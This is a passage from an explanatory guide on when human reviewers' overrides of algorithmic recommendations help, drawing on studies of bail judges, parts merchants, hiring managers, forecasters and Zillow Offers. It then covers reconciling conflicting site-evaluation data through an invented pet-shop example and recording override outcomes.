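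The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm equally often and at the same levels of risk. They also gave similar weight to the facts it used, so the difference lay in how they used other facts. The weaker judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although these facts were only weakly related to risk. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, although these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, and the weaker ones gave more weight to race.

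The stronger judges also more often ordered drug treatment or supervision as a condition of release, while the weaker judges more often set money bail, even though the report contained nothing about what a defendant could afford. If supervision itself prevents some misconduct, part of the stronger judges' advantage comes from reducing the risk rather than predicting it.

The researchers then looked at judges' decisions after they heard a shocking case, in which someone released before trial had been arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime. The case was unrelated to the defendants who came next, and someone else had usually made the decision to release the person. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed. The drop mostly affected defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and misconduct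 did not detectably fall. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

Like Meehl's broken leg, a shocking case is vivid, rare and missing from the model, but it has no bearing on the next defendant. The evidence that only weaker judges react to such a case is suggestive but not conclusive, because each group's figure has a margin of error of more than 4 points.

Years of experience, a law degree, a past career as a prosecutor, gender, race and political party did not distinguish the two groups. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, which gives a roughly one-in-three chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

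### Merchants at a car-parts chain

The bail study sorts people into better and worse reviewers, but an experiment at a US retailer of replacement car parts suggests that the same reviewers can be good at one kind of case and bad at another. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), the reviewers were merchants, the employees who decide which parts each store stocks.

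Auto parts are hard to stock because a car has about 30,000 of them, most of which fit no other model, and a customer whose car won't start will go to another shop if the part isn't there. One auto parts chain built a tool that forecast demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales, and flagged weak sellers for removal. Merchants rejected more than half of its recommendations and kept the parts. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the chain's 12-month test of these decisions on more than 30,000 products. The chain followed the merchants' overrides in some randomly chosen stores and ignored them in the others.

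The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it by more than 23% for parts in their growth stage, meaning those new to the market. The loss came from mature and declining parts, which made up the great majority of the range.

A tool that learns from past sales has little data on a new part, but a merchant at an auto parts chain can ask the supplier about it. While a car is under warranty, its owner takes it to a dealership for repairs, and the dealership buys parts from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer sees which parts fail long before the chain sells any. If a supplier mentions that dealers have been ordering twice as many of a new water pump as expected, the merchant can guess that drivers will soon need the same pump from the chain, as their warranties run out. The same conversation adds little for a pump that has been on sale for ten years, because the chain's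 own records already show the demand.

In interviews, the merchants confirmed that such conversations happen all the time. The explanation is still partly a guess, because the profit figures don't show which overrides came from a supplier's tip and which from a reluctance to drop a familiar product. The experiment also tested only overrides in which merchants kept parts that the tool recommended removing, so its results don't cover parts that the merchants would have removed and the tool would have kept.

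Kesavan and Kushwaha later ran another experiment with Steele at a spare-parts chain, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. This time merchants could change the demand forecast, which an algorithm then used to set the stock. Profit was 4.92% higher than with no human intervention.

An appendix by Kesavan and colleagues, covering 17,476 products and 24 merchants, shows that the gain from overrides was again uneven. The merchants' overrides cut the forecast's average squared error by about 60% for new products but made almost no difference for established ones. Two-thirds of the extra profit came from the 10% of products that had earned the most the year before. Among products that earned little, overrides sometimes reduced profit.

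The two experiments seem to support letting experts supply facts and leaving the calculation to the algorithm. This is similar to the previous section's advice to start from the algorithm's number and adjust it only for new information. But the experiments covered different decisions, and neither randomly assigned some merchants to veto the output and others to change the input, so the contrast could have other causes.

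The appendix also explains why a merchant with real information can still make a forecast worse. Every adjustment contains some information and some noise. Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 100 and the true figure is 120. Any adjusted forecast between 100 and 140 is an improvement, so a merchant who correctly hears that demand is rising can misjudge the increase considerably and still improve the forecast. But a merchant who overreacts and enters 150 raises the error from 20 to 30.

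### Hiring managers

Merchants could call their suppliers for extra information, but hiring managers get theirs mostly from a CV and an interview. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) found signs that managers used that information poorly.

One study covered 15 companies that hire for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they liked. Half the workers in the data stayed about 99 days or less, and they spent their first weeks in paid training, so a hire who stayed longer was worth considerably more. Workers hired after the companies introduced the test stayed substantially longer.

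Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one did. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even after the researchers accounted for applicants' scores. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more should have ended up with better workers.

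Managers might have made exceptions to hire people who would leave early but work faster. However, at the companies that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no evidence that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

Nobody assigned managers at random to make more or fewer exceptions, so this is weaker evidence than the car-parts experiment. The data also don't include job offers. If three green applicants turn a job down and the manager then hires a yellow one, the hire looks like an exception, even though the manager never chose to make one. Bad pay or an unpleasant office could lead more applicants to refuse jobs and more employees to quit, without any bad judgement by the manager. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit this problem in their analysis.

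The result compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, so even if it is right, it doesn't show that managers should make none. A manager's first few exceptions could be good, for applicants with an obvious strength, and the later ones much worse.

### Sales forecasters

Companies that sell physical goods often use software to forecast demand and let staff adjust the result. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) draws on more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts. The food company adjusted 91%, and the drug company held 17 meetings a month to discuss them.

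Outside the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points, mainly because of the large ones. Small adjustments made little difference, and *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), a fuller analysis of the forecasts, found that they often reduced accuracy.

Fildes and Goodwin think that large changes work better because they take some courage. A planner who cuts a forecast from 10,000 to 4,000 will have to explain it if sales reach 10,000, so they are likely to do it only with solid information, such as news that a big customer is leaving. A planner needs no such reason to change 10,000 to 9,800, and the change may show only that someone looked at the forecast. A company can't get the same benefit by banning small adjustments, because planners could make larger ones instead.

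Downward adjustments to forecasts were much more likely to help than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, which always makes a forecast worse. The most likely reason is optimism. A planner who hears about next month's promotion from the sales team may also come to share the team's hopes for it.

Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the three companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. That probably overstates the harm done by upward adjustments, because they measure error as a percentage of sales, so a wrong upward adjustment can raise the average far more than a wrong downward one. A forecast of 300 when sales are 100 has an error of 200%, while a forecast of 100 when sales are 300 has an error of only 67%, although both miss by 200 units. This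 doesn't affect the finding that so many upward adjustments went the wrong way.

The retailer shows how easily a study can misjudge an override. Its upward adjustments seemed to double the average error, from 32% to 65%. But its planners were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, which is more than they expected to sell, rather than predicting sales. If a planner expects to sell 500 units and orders 550 to be safe, sales of 500 don't prove the planner wrong. The planners still called these figures forecasts, so a colleague could easily have taken 550 as the expected sales.

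More recent data are less favourable. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved results for only slightly more than half of products. Upward changes again did worse, and large downward ones did best. The researchers found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked. Forecasters often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

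### Zillow Offers

In November 2021 the US property company Zillow announced it would close Zillow Offers, which bought, renovated and resold homes. People often cite the closure as a warning about algorithms, usually arguing that human review would have prevented the losses.

To decide what to pay for a home, the business needed to predict what it would sell for after renovation, perhaps months later. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter. The write-down averages about $31,000 for each home bought in the third quarter. The company planned to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each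 on average, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). It therefore overpaid by very roughly 8%.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of prediction. He said that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

A company can lose money using a model that is right on average if sellers know more than it does about their homes. Andrew Knight of RICS, a professional body for surveyors, suggests that Zillow's valuations may have been accurate overall, but that the owners who sold to it tended to have the homes it should have avoided. Suppose a company makes 1,000 offers, half of them $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low. If 30% of owners accept the high offers and 10% accept the low ones, the company buys 150 overpriced homes and 50 underpriced ones. It overpays by an average of $10,000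 per home, even though its offers were right on average.

**A change in the market.** A national index of house prices rose by nearly 20% in the year to August 2021, its largest annual increase ever (Carlson, 2021, *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow's real estate stumbles*). Prices did not crash, but even a slowdown can hurt a buyer who expects the boom to continue. At 20% a year, a $400,000 home gains about $38,000 in six months. If prices level off instead, a forecast that included this gain is too high by more than the average write-down.

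Zillow had also decided to grow its home-buying business quickly. The business's revenue had risen by 531% in a year, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. In October, Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes, citing a backlog of renovations. A backlog makes forecasting harder because renovation delays mean that sale prices must be predicted further ahead. Buying three homes for each one sold also made the pricing error about three times as expensive. At the same write-down of $31,000 per home, the total would have been roughly $95 million if Zillow had bought only as many homes as it sold that quarter.

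These explanations are compatible, and the published losses don't show how much each contributed. They also don't show which prices staff had approved or changed, or how much freedom staff had to lower an offer. So we can't tell from the losses whether Zillow had too little human review or review that didn't work.

Human review would have helped most with sellers who knew more than the model. Someone who visits a home can notice a damp basement or motorway noise. In the example above, if a valuer corrects half of the overpriced offers to the right price and 20% of those owners still accept, the average overpayment falls from $10,000 to about $2,900.

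The same valuer would have helped much less in a slowdown, because people usually value a home from recent sales nearby, and those prices came from the same boom. Each purchase could look reasonable while the company as a whole was paying too much. Somebody had to compare predicted with actual selling prices across thousands of homes and have the authority to cut every offer or stop buying. By November, it was also too late for reviews of individual purchases to help with many homes. Zillow expected most of its fourth-quarter losses to come from homes it had not yet bought, presumably because it had already signed the contracts.

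If the company was determined to grow, more human involvement could have raised the prices it paid for homes. An employee with a target for the number of homes to buy has the same reason to be optimistic as a planner who has just spoken to the sales team. Knight also warns that a badly managed reviewer can add human error and bias to an algorithm's decisions. The popular explanation may be right about some of the homes, but the evidence doesn't show that it accounts for the whole loss.

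### Where expertise helps, and why seniority is a poor guide

Expert knowledge helped when it came from a source the model didn't have and was useful for predicting the outcome. The merchants had information from their suppliers, and the call workers in Allegheny County had the family records that a faulty query had turned into zeros. Access alone was not enough, because the weaker bail judges read the same reports as the stronger ones. Experts also had to ignore facts that were striking but didn't help predict the outcome. Overrides also seem to turn out better when a mistake would be costly or embarrassing for the expert, as with large forecast changes and the car parts that earned the most.

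Seniority shows how long someone has made decisions, but not whether they found out how those decisions turned out. Without that feedback, 20 years of practice can strengthen a habit without improving it. Bail judges often don't get it, because a rearrested defendant's case usually goes to a different judge, and nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done. The recruiters in the hiring study were unlikely to manage the people they hired, so they may not have noticed who quit after a month. None of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed kept an effective record of why its planners had changed a forecast.

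None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and a sample of only 62 judges could have been too small to detect a modest benefit from experience. But a senior title alone is not enough evidence for giving someone more freedom to override.

Past results are a better guide. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge whose misconduct rate was 1 point above the algorithm's in the first half was about 0.7 points above it in the second. But judging reviewers this way takes many cases. The judges had about 600 each, and the researchers still considered most of the individual estimates too imprecise to rate a particular judge. An organisation whose reviewers handle fewer cases will usually learn more by pooling them and comparing types of case. The car-parts chain, for example, could see that it should listen to its merchants about new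 parts without knowing which merchants were the best.

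## Evaluating a property site when the data conflict

The car-parts chain in the previous section could compare thousands of overrides within a year, but a retailer that opens new shops may choose only a handful of sites a year, and each choice can commit it to years of rent. The retailer can't wait for results to find out whether its reviewers do better than the AI, so a reviewer has to test the evidence for each recommendation before anyone signs a lease. Much of that evidence comes from outside suppliers, and their figures often conflict.

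### How a model ranks sites

A site-evaluation model estimates how well a shop would do at each available address and ranks them by that estimate. The table shows the usual inputs.

| Input | What the model uses it for | How two sources can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | Number of potential customers | One count includes the car park next door |
| Residents' income | Spending per customer | One source gives the median, the other the mean |
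| Competitors | Share of local trade the shop can win | One list includes a rival that has closed |
| Access | Customers' travel time | One source measures in a straight line, the other along roads |
| Zoning | Whether the law allows a shop there | The map is older than the rules |
| Flood risk | Cost of insurance and repairs | One model covers rivers, the other also covers heavy rain |
| Rent | Fixed costs | One figure leaves out service charges |

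Some models give each input points and add them up. A site where zoning forbids shops can then rank first because it scores well on everything else. Zoning works better as a condition that a site has to meet before the model ranks it. The other inputs are easier to compare if the model converts them into money, since nobody can say how many points of flood risk a point of income is worth.

To estimate the share of trade a shop can win, analysts often use a formula that David Huff published in the 1960s. Wieland (2026), in *huff*, describes it as the classical and most popular model of its kind. It assumes that people prefer attractive shops and dislike travelling:

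share of trips to a shop = (S^α ÷ D^β) ÷ (sum of S^α ÷ D^β for all the shops people could choose)

S is the shop's attractiveness, such as its floor area, and D is the distance or travel time. The exponents α and β set how much each matters. Suppose α is 1, β is 2, and the residents of a neighbourhood make 9,000 shopping trips a month, with three shops to choose from.

| Shop | Floor area | Travel time | Area ÷ time² | Share | Trips a month |
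|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New shop | 1,000 m² | 5 minutes | 40 | 53% | 4,800 |
| Rival A | 3,000 m² | 10 minutes | 30 | 40% | 3,600 |
| Rival B | 2,000 m² | 20 minutes | 5 | 7% | 600 |

The model repeats this for every neighbourhood and adds up the trips to the new shop.

The result depends heavily on the exponents. If β is 1 instead of 2, the new shop's share falls from 53% to 33%, or 3,000 trips. Liang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating the dynamic Huff model for business analysis using location big data*, warn that analysts have often chosen α and β arbitrarily. They instead searched for the values that best matched visits recorded by mobile phones in ten US cities in late 2018. The typical distance from home to a supermarket was 3.8 km in Philadelphia and 8.4 km in Dallas, so exponents fitted in one city could mislead a retailer in the other.

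Fitting the model to phone data also carries any errors in those data into its predictions. If a supplier's count for a site matches the prediction of a Huff model fitted to the same supplier's counts, the match is weak confirmation because both figures could reflect the same errors.

Other simplifications affect some shops more than others. A related model in *Quantifying Retail Agglomeration using Diverse Spatial Data* (2016) assumes that all consumers have the same budget and make each trip only to shop. It underestimated visits to large supermarkets with few other shops nearby. A reviewer should be especially careful with a shop that depends on commuters, because a model built on trips from home will leave many of them out.

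### Why two visit counts can differ

Most visit counts come from phone apps that record the phone's location with the owner's permission. A supplier combines data from many apps, matches each stop to a nearby place, and may scale up the result to estimate total visits. Two suppliers can differ at any of these steps.

*Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) assigns each stop to the nearest venue within 100 metres. The median distance to that venue was about 21 metres, enough to span several small shops. The nearest venue may be the wrong one. In an older data set, described in *Personalized Visited-POI Assignment to Individual Raw GPS Trajectories* (2019), the place a person had visited was on average about the 15th nearest to the recorded stop.

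A badly placed or blurred boundary can hide the effect of a beach closure on visitor counts. Duff, Antia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Mobility Data for Recreation Monitoring*, examined phone data from four suppliers. After an oil spill in October 2021, the authorities fenced off several Californian beaches. One supplier's count fell at Bolsa Chica, which has little else nearby, but hardly changed at Laguna Beach. Duff and colleagues suggest that the Laguna Beach count may have included people in a park that stayed open on the other side of the boardwalk.

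A supplier's count of people at a site can change from one date to another because its sample of phones has changed. At a cruise-ship dock in Haines, Alaska, one supplier's estimate of visitors fell sharply between 2019 and 2022, while landing records showed a rise of nearly 50%. The supplier explained that disruptions in the market for location data had greatly changed its sample. A retailer that relied on those estimates would have wrongly concluded that visits were falling sharply.

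Someone who comes to a shopping centre four times in a month makes four visits but is one unique visitor. Counts of unique visitors can also differ depending on the period they cover. *Multiscale Dynamic Human Mobility Flow Dataset in the U.S* (2020) explains that its weekly figures count a person once a week at each place, however often they go there. Adding up seven daily counts will therefore give a higher number than one weekly count, because people who come on several days are counted each day.

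**Sampling.** *Using Smartphone Location Data for Strategy Research* (Hou, Poliquin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Advan, a widely used supplier, estimates that its data cover about 10% of the US population. The sample resembles the population fairly well at the state level, but it excludes children under 16 and has underrepresented Hispanic and low-income people. These gaps matter more for a toy shop near a school than for a furniture shop.

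The scaling can also go wrong at a single site. Suppose a supplier records 2,700 visits by phones in its sample and assumes the sample covers 10% of visitors, so it estimates 27,000 visits. If the sample covers only 7% of visitors to this site, the real figure is about 38,600. Coverage can vary more than that. At a baseball stadium in Milwaukee, Duff and colleagues found roughly one phone in the data for every 25 to 100 tickets sold during the 2019 season.

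Some suppliers estimate visits to a place from its other characteristics, such as the number of people who live nearby, rather than observing them directly. *Modeling recreational visitation at Bureau of Land Management sites* (Hanson, Wood and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that combined phone data with such characteristics to predict visits to US public lands. At sites outside its training data, its predictions were off by an average of 79.7%.

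These studies cover parks, beaches, docks and stadiums, so they don't show how large the errors are for a row of shops. Shops are closer together than parks, which makes it harder to assign a stop to the right place, but they may have steadier visitor numbers. Duff and colleagues' data end in 2024, and suppliers may have improved since.

Phone counts may still be good enough to rank sites. If a supplier captures 7% of visitors everywhere instead of the 10% it assumes, all its estimates are 30% too low, but the ranking is right. Duff and colleagues consider comparing sites a more promising use of the data than tracking changes over time, provided the boundaries are right. But a retailer deciding whether a site will cover its costs needs the actual number of visitors, which a ranking doesn't provide.

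### Flood maps and zoning maps

Flood maps can conflict even when each is reasonable, because they may measure different risks. In the US, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes the official maps, which mark areas with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. Regulators use these maps to decide who must buy flood insurance. Maps from private companies often include flooding from heavy rain.

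*Not all flood maps are created equal* (Roychowdhury, Bareket-Shavit and colleagues, 2024) compares FEMA's flood maps with those of the company Fathom for 24,691 buildings owned by the state of California. About 2,800 buildings were at risk on at least one map, but only 347 were at risk on both. Nearly the same number of buildings were at risk on each map, so anyone who compared only the totals would have missed the conflict. FEMA's maps are based on detailed local studies of larger rivers and streams, while Fathom uses less precise national data that also capture shallow flooding away from rivers.

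Private maps can conflict with more detailed models too. In *National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management*, Schubert, Mach and Sanders compared data from the company First Street with their own model of Los Angeles, which includes street drains. The two agreed only about a quarter of the time on which properties were at risk. The paper also cites a comparison between FEMA's maps and the national model that First Street uses, which found 55% agreement across the country but only 23% in the most built-up areas, where many shops are.

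FEMA's maps aren't necessarily the safer choice in a city. *Underprediction of Urban Flood Risks*, a post by researchers who studied Los Angeles, estimates that 10 to 40 times as many people are exposed to a 1% annual chance of flooding as FEMA's maps suggest. At Camp Mystic in Texas, where a flood killed more than two dozen people in 2025, First Street's maps showed more buildings at risk than FEMA's did, according to NPR's *New data reveals FEMA missed major flood risks at Camp Mystic* (2025). But journalists examined this single site because it had flooded, so it can't show which maps are better in general.

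A reviewer should therefore choose the map to fit the question. Roychowdhury and colleagues recommend using FEMA's maps to comply with flood rules and combining both kinds of map for planning. If the retailer mainly needs the monthly cost of the risk, an insurer's quote for the address is more useful than either map. The reviewer should also check what period each risk figure covers, because a 1% chance of flooding each year is the same risk as a 26% chance over 30 years.

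When a zoning map conflicts with the ordinance it illustrates, the ordinance has legal priority. The online map may be out of date. Suppose it shows a site as commercial, but the council voted two months ago to allow only housing there. A shop there would be illegal even if the AI read the map correctly. Even a current map can leave out a condition in the ordinance. If the ordinance requires one parking space for every 30 m² of floor area, a 300 m² shop needs ten spaces, and a site with six doesn't qualify without an exemption. The reviewer should read the ordinance in force, with its latest amendments, and get written confirmation from the planning office before the retailer signs a lease.

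### A procedure for conflicting figures

A reviewer could spend weeks resolving every difference between the sources. The following steps limit the work to differences that matter.

1. **List the claims on which the recommendation rests.** Write down the source and date of each figure. An assumption that appears in no source, such as the share of visitors who will buy something, belongs on the list too.
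2. **Find the conflict that would change the decision.** Repeat the calculation with each of the conflicting figures. If the recommendation is the same either way, leave that conflict alone for now.
3. **Trace both figures to their origin.** Ask each supplier for the boundary on a map, the dates, the definition of a visit, the number of phones and the method of scaling up.
4. **Prefer the more direct and current source.** A signed lease is better evidence of the rent than an advertisement, and a count at the entrance is better evidence of visits than a model. If the more direct source is also older, find out what has changed since.
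5. **Buy the cheapest observation that settles the question.** This may be a call to the planning office, an insurer's quote or a person with a clicker at the door.
6. **Never average figures that measure different things.** The average of 30,000 visits and 10,000 unique visitors is 20,000, which is neither the number of visits nor the number of people.

Averaging makes sense for repeated measurements of the same thing. Chance affects the counts from any two ordinary weeks at the same entrance, so their average is usually more reliable than either count alone.

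The reviewer can also test a supplier on a question with a known answer, as Duff and colleagues did with closed beaches. If the shop unit has stood empty since March, almost nobody has visited it, so a count of 3,000 visits in April must come from people next door or on the pavement. A retailer with existing shops can compare the supplier's figures for them with its own door counts.

Counting visitors for an hour is sometimes enough for a first check. Liang and colleagues' version of the Huff model uses the share of a shop's weekly visits that falls in each hour of the week. If 90 people arrive in an hour that usually accounts for 1.5% of weekly visits, the week's total is about 6,000. One hour can be unusually busy or quiet, so this check can catch a weekly figure that is wrong by a factor of three but not one that is wrong by 20%.

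Direct counts need checking as well. *Trends in urban flows* (2025) describes sensors that detect the Wi-Fi signals of phones near shops. The sensors vary in range and miss all visitors when unplugged. Hanson and colleagues used counts from public lands only where staff were reasonably sure that the counters caught most visitors and counted nobody twice. For a row of shops, this means covering every entrance and having a person count alongside the sensors for a few hours.

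### How appraisers reconcile different values

Property appraisers regularly have to reach one value from several estimates that disagree. They can estimate a home's value from the sale prices of similar homes, from the cost of building it again, or from the rent it could earn. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from US lenders, sets out how appraisers should reconcile these estimates in *B4-1.3-11, Valuation Analysis and Reconciliation* (2025). They must consider how reliable each approach is and how good its data are, and report which approach they gave the most weight. They may not simply average the values, but they may use a weighted average if they explain it. The final value must lie within the range of the estimates.

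Suppose an appraiser values an old house at $400,000 from recent sales, $460,000 from building costs and $390,000 from rents. The average is about $417,000. But if six very similar houses on the same street have sold this year, and the building cost estimate depends on a guess about how worn the house is, the appraiser has good reason to stay close to $400,000.

US professional standards also require appraisers to keep the data and analysis that support their opinion, according to The Appraisal Foundation's *USPAP Standards 1 4* (2021). A site reviewer can do the same with little effort. If a shop fails three years later, the retailer will want to know which visit count the reviewer relied on and why.

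An appraiser's three approaches all estimate market value, so a final figure outside their range would be hard to defend. A site reviewer shouldn't apply the same rule to visit counts, because two counts may share a fault. If both suppliers included the neighbour's car park, the real number of visits could be lower than either figure, and a careful count at the entrance should replace them both.

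### Worked example: an invented shop

The shop, its suppliers and all the figures in this example are invented. A chain of pet shops is considering an empty unit in a small row of shops, and its AI recommends "open". The recommendation is based on 42,000 visits a month to the row. The chain expects 5% of visits to lead to a purchase, and each purchase contributes $12 after the cost of the goods. Rent, wages and other fixed costs come to $20,000 a month.

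monthly profit = visits × 5% × $12 − $20,000

Each visit is worth 60 cents on average, so the shop breaks even at 33,333 visits. With 42,000 visits it would earn $5,200 a month.

The reviewer finds three conflicts in the file. A second supplier reports only 27,000 visits. The AI used one source's figure of $74,000 for average local household income, but another source gives $68,000. FEMA's map shows the site outside the flood area, but a private map shows it inside, and an insurer offers flood cover for $600 a month. For the lower income figure, the reviewer assumes that spending falls in proportion, which reduces the contribution per purchase to about $11.

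| Change to the AI's figures | Profit with 42,000 visits | Profit with 27,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$5,200 | −$3,800 |
| Income of $68,000 | +$3,200 | −$5,100 |
| Flood insurance | +$4,600 | −$4,400 |

In every row, changing the visit count turns a profit into a loss. Neither income nor flood insurance does this alone at either count, so the conflict over visits is the one to resolve.

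Averaging the two counts would be a costly mistake. It gives 34,500 visits and a profit of $700 a month, which seems to support the AI's recommendation.

The reviewer asks both suppliers for the boundaries they used. The first supplier's boundary includes the car park of a garden centre next door, most of whose customers never go near the shops. The second supplier's boundary follows the row of shops. This explains why the first count is higher, but the second could still be wrong if that supplier scaled up its sample badly.

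A week's count at the entrances to the row would cost about $1,500. If the two suppliers' figures seem equally likely, opening the shop without a count has an expected profit of $700 a month. An accurate count would let the chain open only if the shop would be profitable, which raises the expected profit to $2,600 a month. The difference is $114,000 over a five-year lease, so the count is easily worth its price even if it is far from perfect.

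The count finds 5,900 visits in a week, or about 25,600 a month at an average of 4.33 weeks per month. The chain's records from nearby shops show that an average week brings 10% more visitors than this week of the year, so the reviewer raises the estimate to 28,100. At that level the shop would lose about $3,100 a month, or $188,000 over five years, before any flood insurance, so the reviewer rejects the AI's recommendation to open.

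The reviewer first checks how large an error would change the result. The shop would break even if the week's count had been about 7,000, which is 19% higher, or if the seasonal correction should have been 30% instead of 10%. Either is possible, but the reviewer finds no sign of a holiday, bad weather or a missed entrance.

The result is more sensitive to the assumption that 5% of visits lead to a purchase, because a rate of 5.9% would be enough to break even. The rate also has to match the way the chain counts visits. Suppose an existing shop makes 2,000 sales a month and a phone supplier reports 40,000 visits to its row, which gives 5%. If that count includes a neighbour's car park and the real number is 32,000, the rate is 6.25%, and the new shop would make a profit of about $1,100 with 28,100 visits. In the case described here, however, the chain calculated its 5% from entrance counts,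 so the rate is consistent with the new count.

The chain can also go back to the landlord with a lower offer. With flood insurance included, the shop would break even if the rent were about $3,700 a month lower.

### What a local expert can add

Someone familiar with the area, such as the manager of a nearby shop or a delivery driver, may know facts that no supplier has recorded. The reviewer should test that person's claim with the four questions in "Deciding whether to override". Most such claims are easy to check.

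| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Drivers from the north can't turn into the site | Drive the route, and ask the road authority whether the barrier is permanent |
| The pharmacy in the row is about to leave | Ask the landlord and the pharmacy when the lease ends and whether they will renew it |
| The main road will close next spring | Find the road authority's notice, with dates and diversions |

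In the Huff example, the new shop was five minutes from the neighbourhood and won 53% of its trips, or 4,800 a month. If a barrier blocks the turn and forces drivers to take a ten-minute route, the shop's share falls to 22%, or 2,000 trips a month. A model that measures distance in a straight line would miss this. But if the barrier has been there for years, the visits counted at the entrances already reflect its effect. A reviewer who lowered the pet shop's 28,100 visits because of the barrier would count that effect twice.

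A count of this month's visits doesn't show how many the site will lose when a tenant leaves next month. Suppose the week's count had confirmed 42,000 visits, but 10,000 of them were by people who came only for the pharmacy. Without those visits, the pet shop would have 32,000 and lose $800 a month, so the expert's information would reverse the decision. The reviewer can estimate how many visits depend on the pharmacy by asking a few hundred visitors why they came. The landlord may also have found a replacement tenant, and a busy supermarket would bring in more people than the pharmacy did.

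A replacement tenant could also reverse the reviewer's decision to reject the shop. If a signed lease shows that a popular café is moving in, and similar cafés bring 6,000 extra visits a month, the estimate rises from 28,100 to 34,100. The pet shop would then earn $460 a month without flood insurance and lose $140 with it. The insurance didn't affect the decision when the choice was between 42,000 and 27,000 visits, but it does this close to break-even. The reviewer therefore has to revisit the conflicts set aside earlier whenever a new fact changes the estimate.

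**The road closure** can be real and important without changing the decision. Suppose again that the site really has 42,000 visits, and that the closure will halve them for four months. The shop would lose $7,400 a month during the closure instead of earning $5,200, so the closure would cost it $50,400 in all. Its profit over a five-year lease would still be about $262,000. The chain should open the shop, but it could ask for a few months without rent or wait until the road reopens.

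An expert's opinion deserves less weight when there is no fact behind it. Suppose the chain's regional manager, who has opened 20 shops, looks at the count of 5,900 and says that the row has a good feel and that the week must have been a bad one. The reviewer can check the second claim against sales at the chain's nearby shops. If they were normal that week, a bad week is an unlikely explanation. The good feel is harder to check, so the reviewer asks when the manager has seen the row busy. The manager says Saturday lunchtime, which the count already included, so this gives no reason to adjust it.

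The rejection should stand, because the shop would need 19% more visitors than the estimate and nothing suggests where they would come from. The manager may still have noticed something they can't put into words. If they still disagree, the chain can pay for another week's count and agree beforehand on what result would reverse the decision. The two weeks would have to average about 7,000 visits, so the second would need about 8,100.

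## Measuring whether overrides help

The pet-shop chain's reviewer can use the notes in the file to justify rejecting one site. To find out whether overrides help in general, an organisation needs a few facts about every case, including those where the reviewer accepted the recommendation.

### What to record

| Item | Example from a loan | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Refuse, 25% chance of default | It would have been the decision without a reviewer |
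| First judgement | Approve | It is what the reviewer would have decided without the AI |
| Final decision | Approve | A difference from the recommendation is an override |
| Fact relied on | A relative has guaranteed half of any loss | Someone can check it and look for other cases like it |
| Time spent | 14 minutes | It is the main cost of the review |
| Outcome | Repaid after two years | It helps to show who was right |

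The software should save the recommendation as the reviewer saw it, along with the model version. If the developers update the model in March, a rerun in April may give a different answer for a January case.

The fact that a reviewer relied on is the hardest item to collect. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, covers more than 4 million overrides of prescription warnings. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override" from a menu, which identifies who decided but not why. They typed their own reason in only 13,461 cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC". A form that asks for one fact and its source would be more useful. It should also let reviewers answer "no new fact, I read the evidence differently" so that they don't invent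 a fact to complete the form.

### Why the override rate proves little

Overrides can raise or lower accuracy at the same override rate. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers override 100, or 10%. Accuracy rises from 90% to 100% if they override the 100 wrong recommendations, but falls to 80% if they override only correct ones.

A low override rate can mean that the model is good or that nobody is checking it, and a high rate can be harmless. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement, which, if they did so, is a sensible step before changing a patient's medicine.

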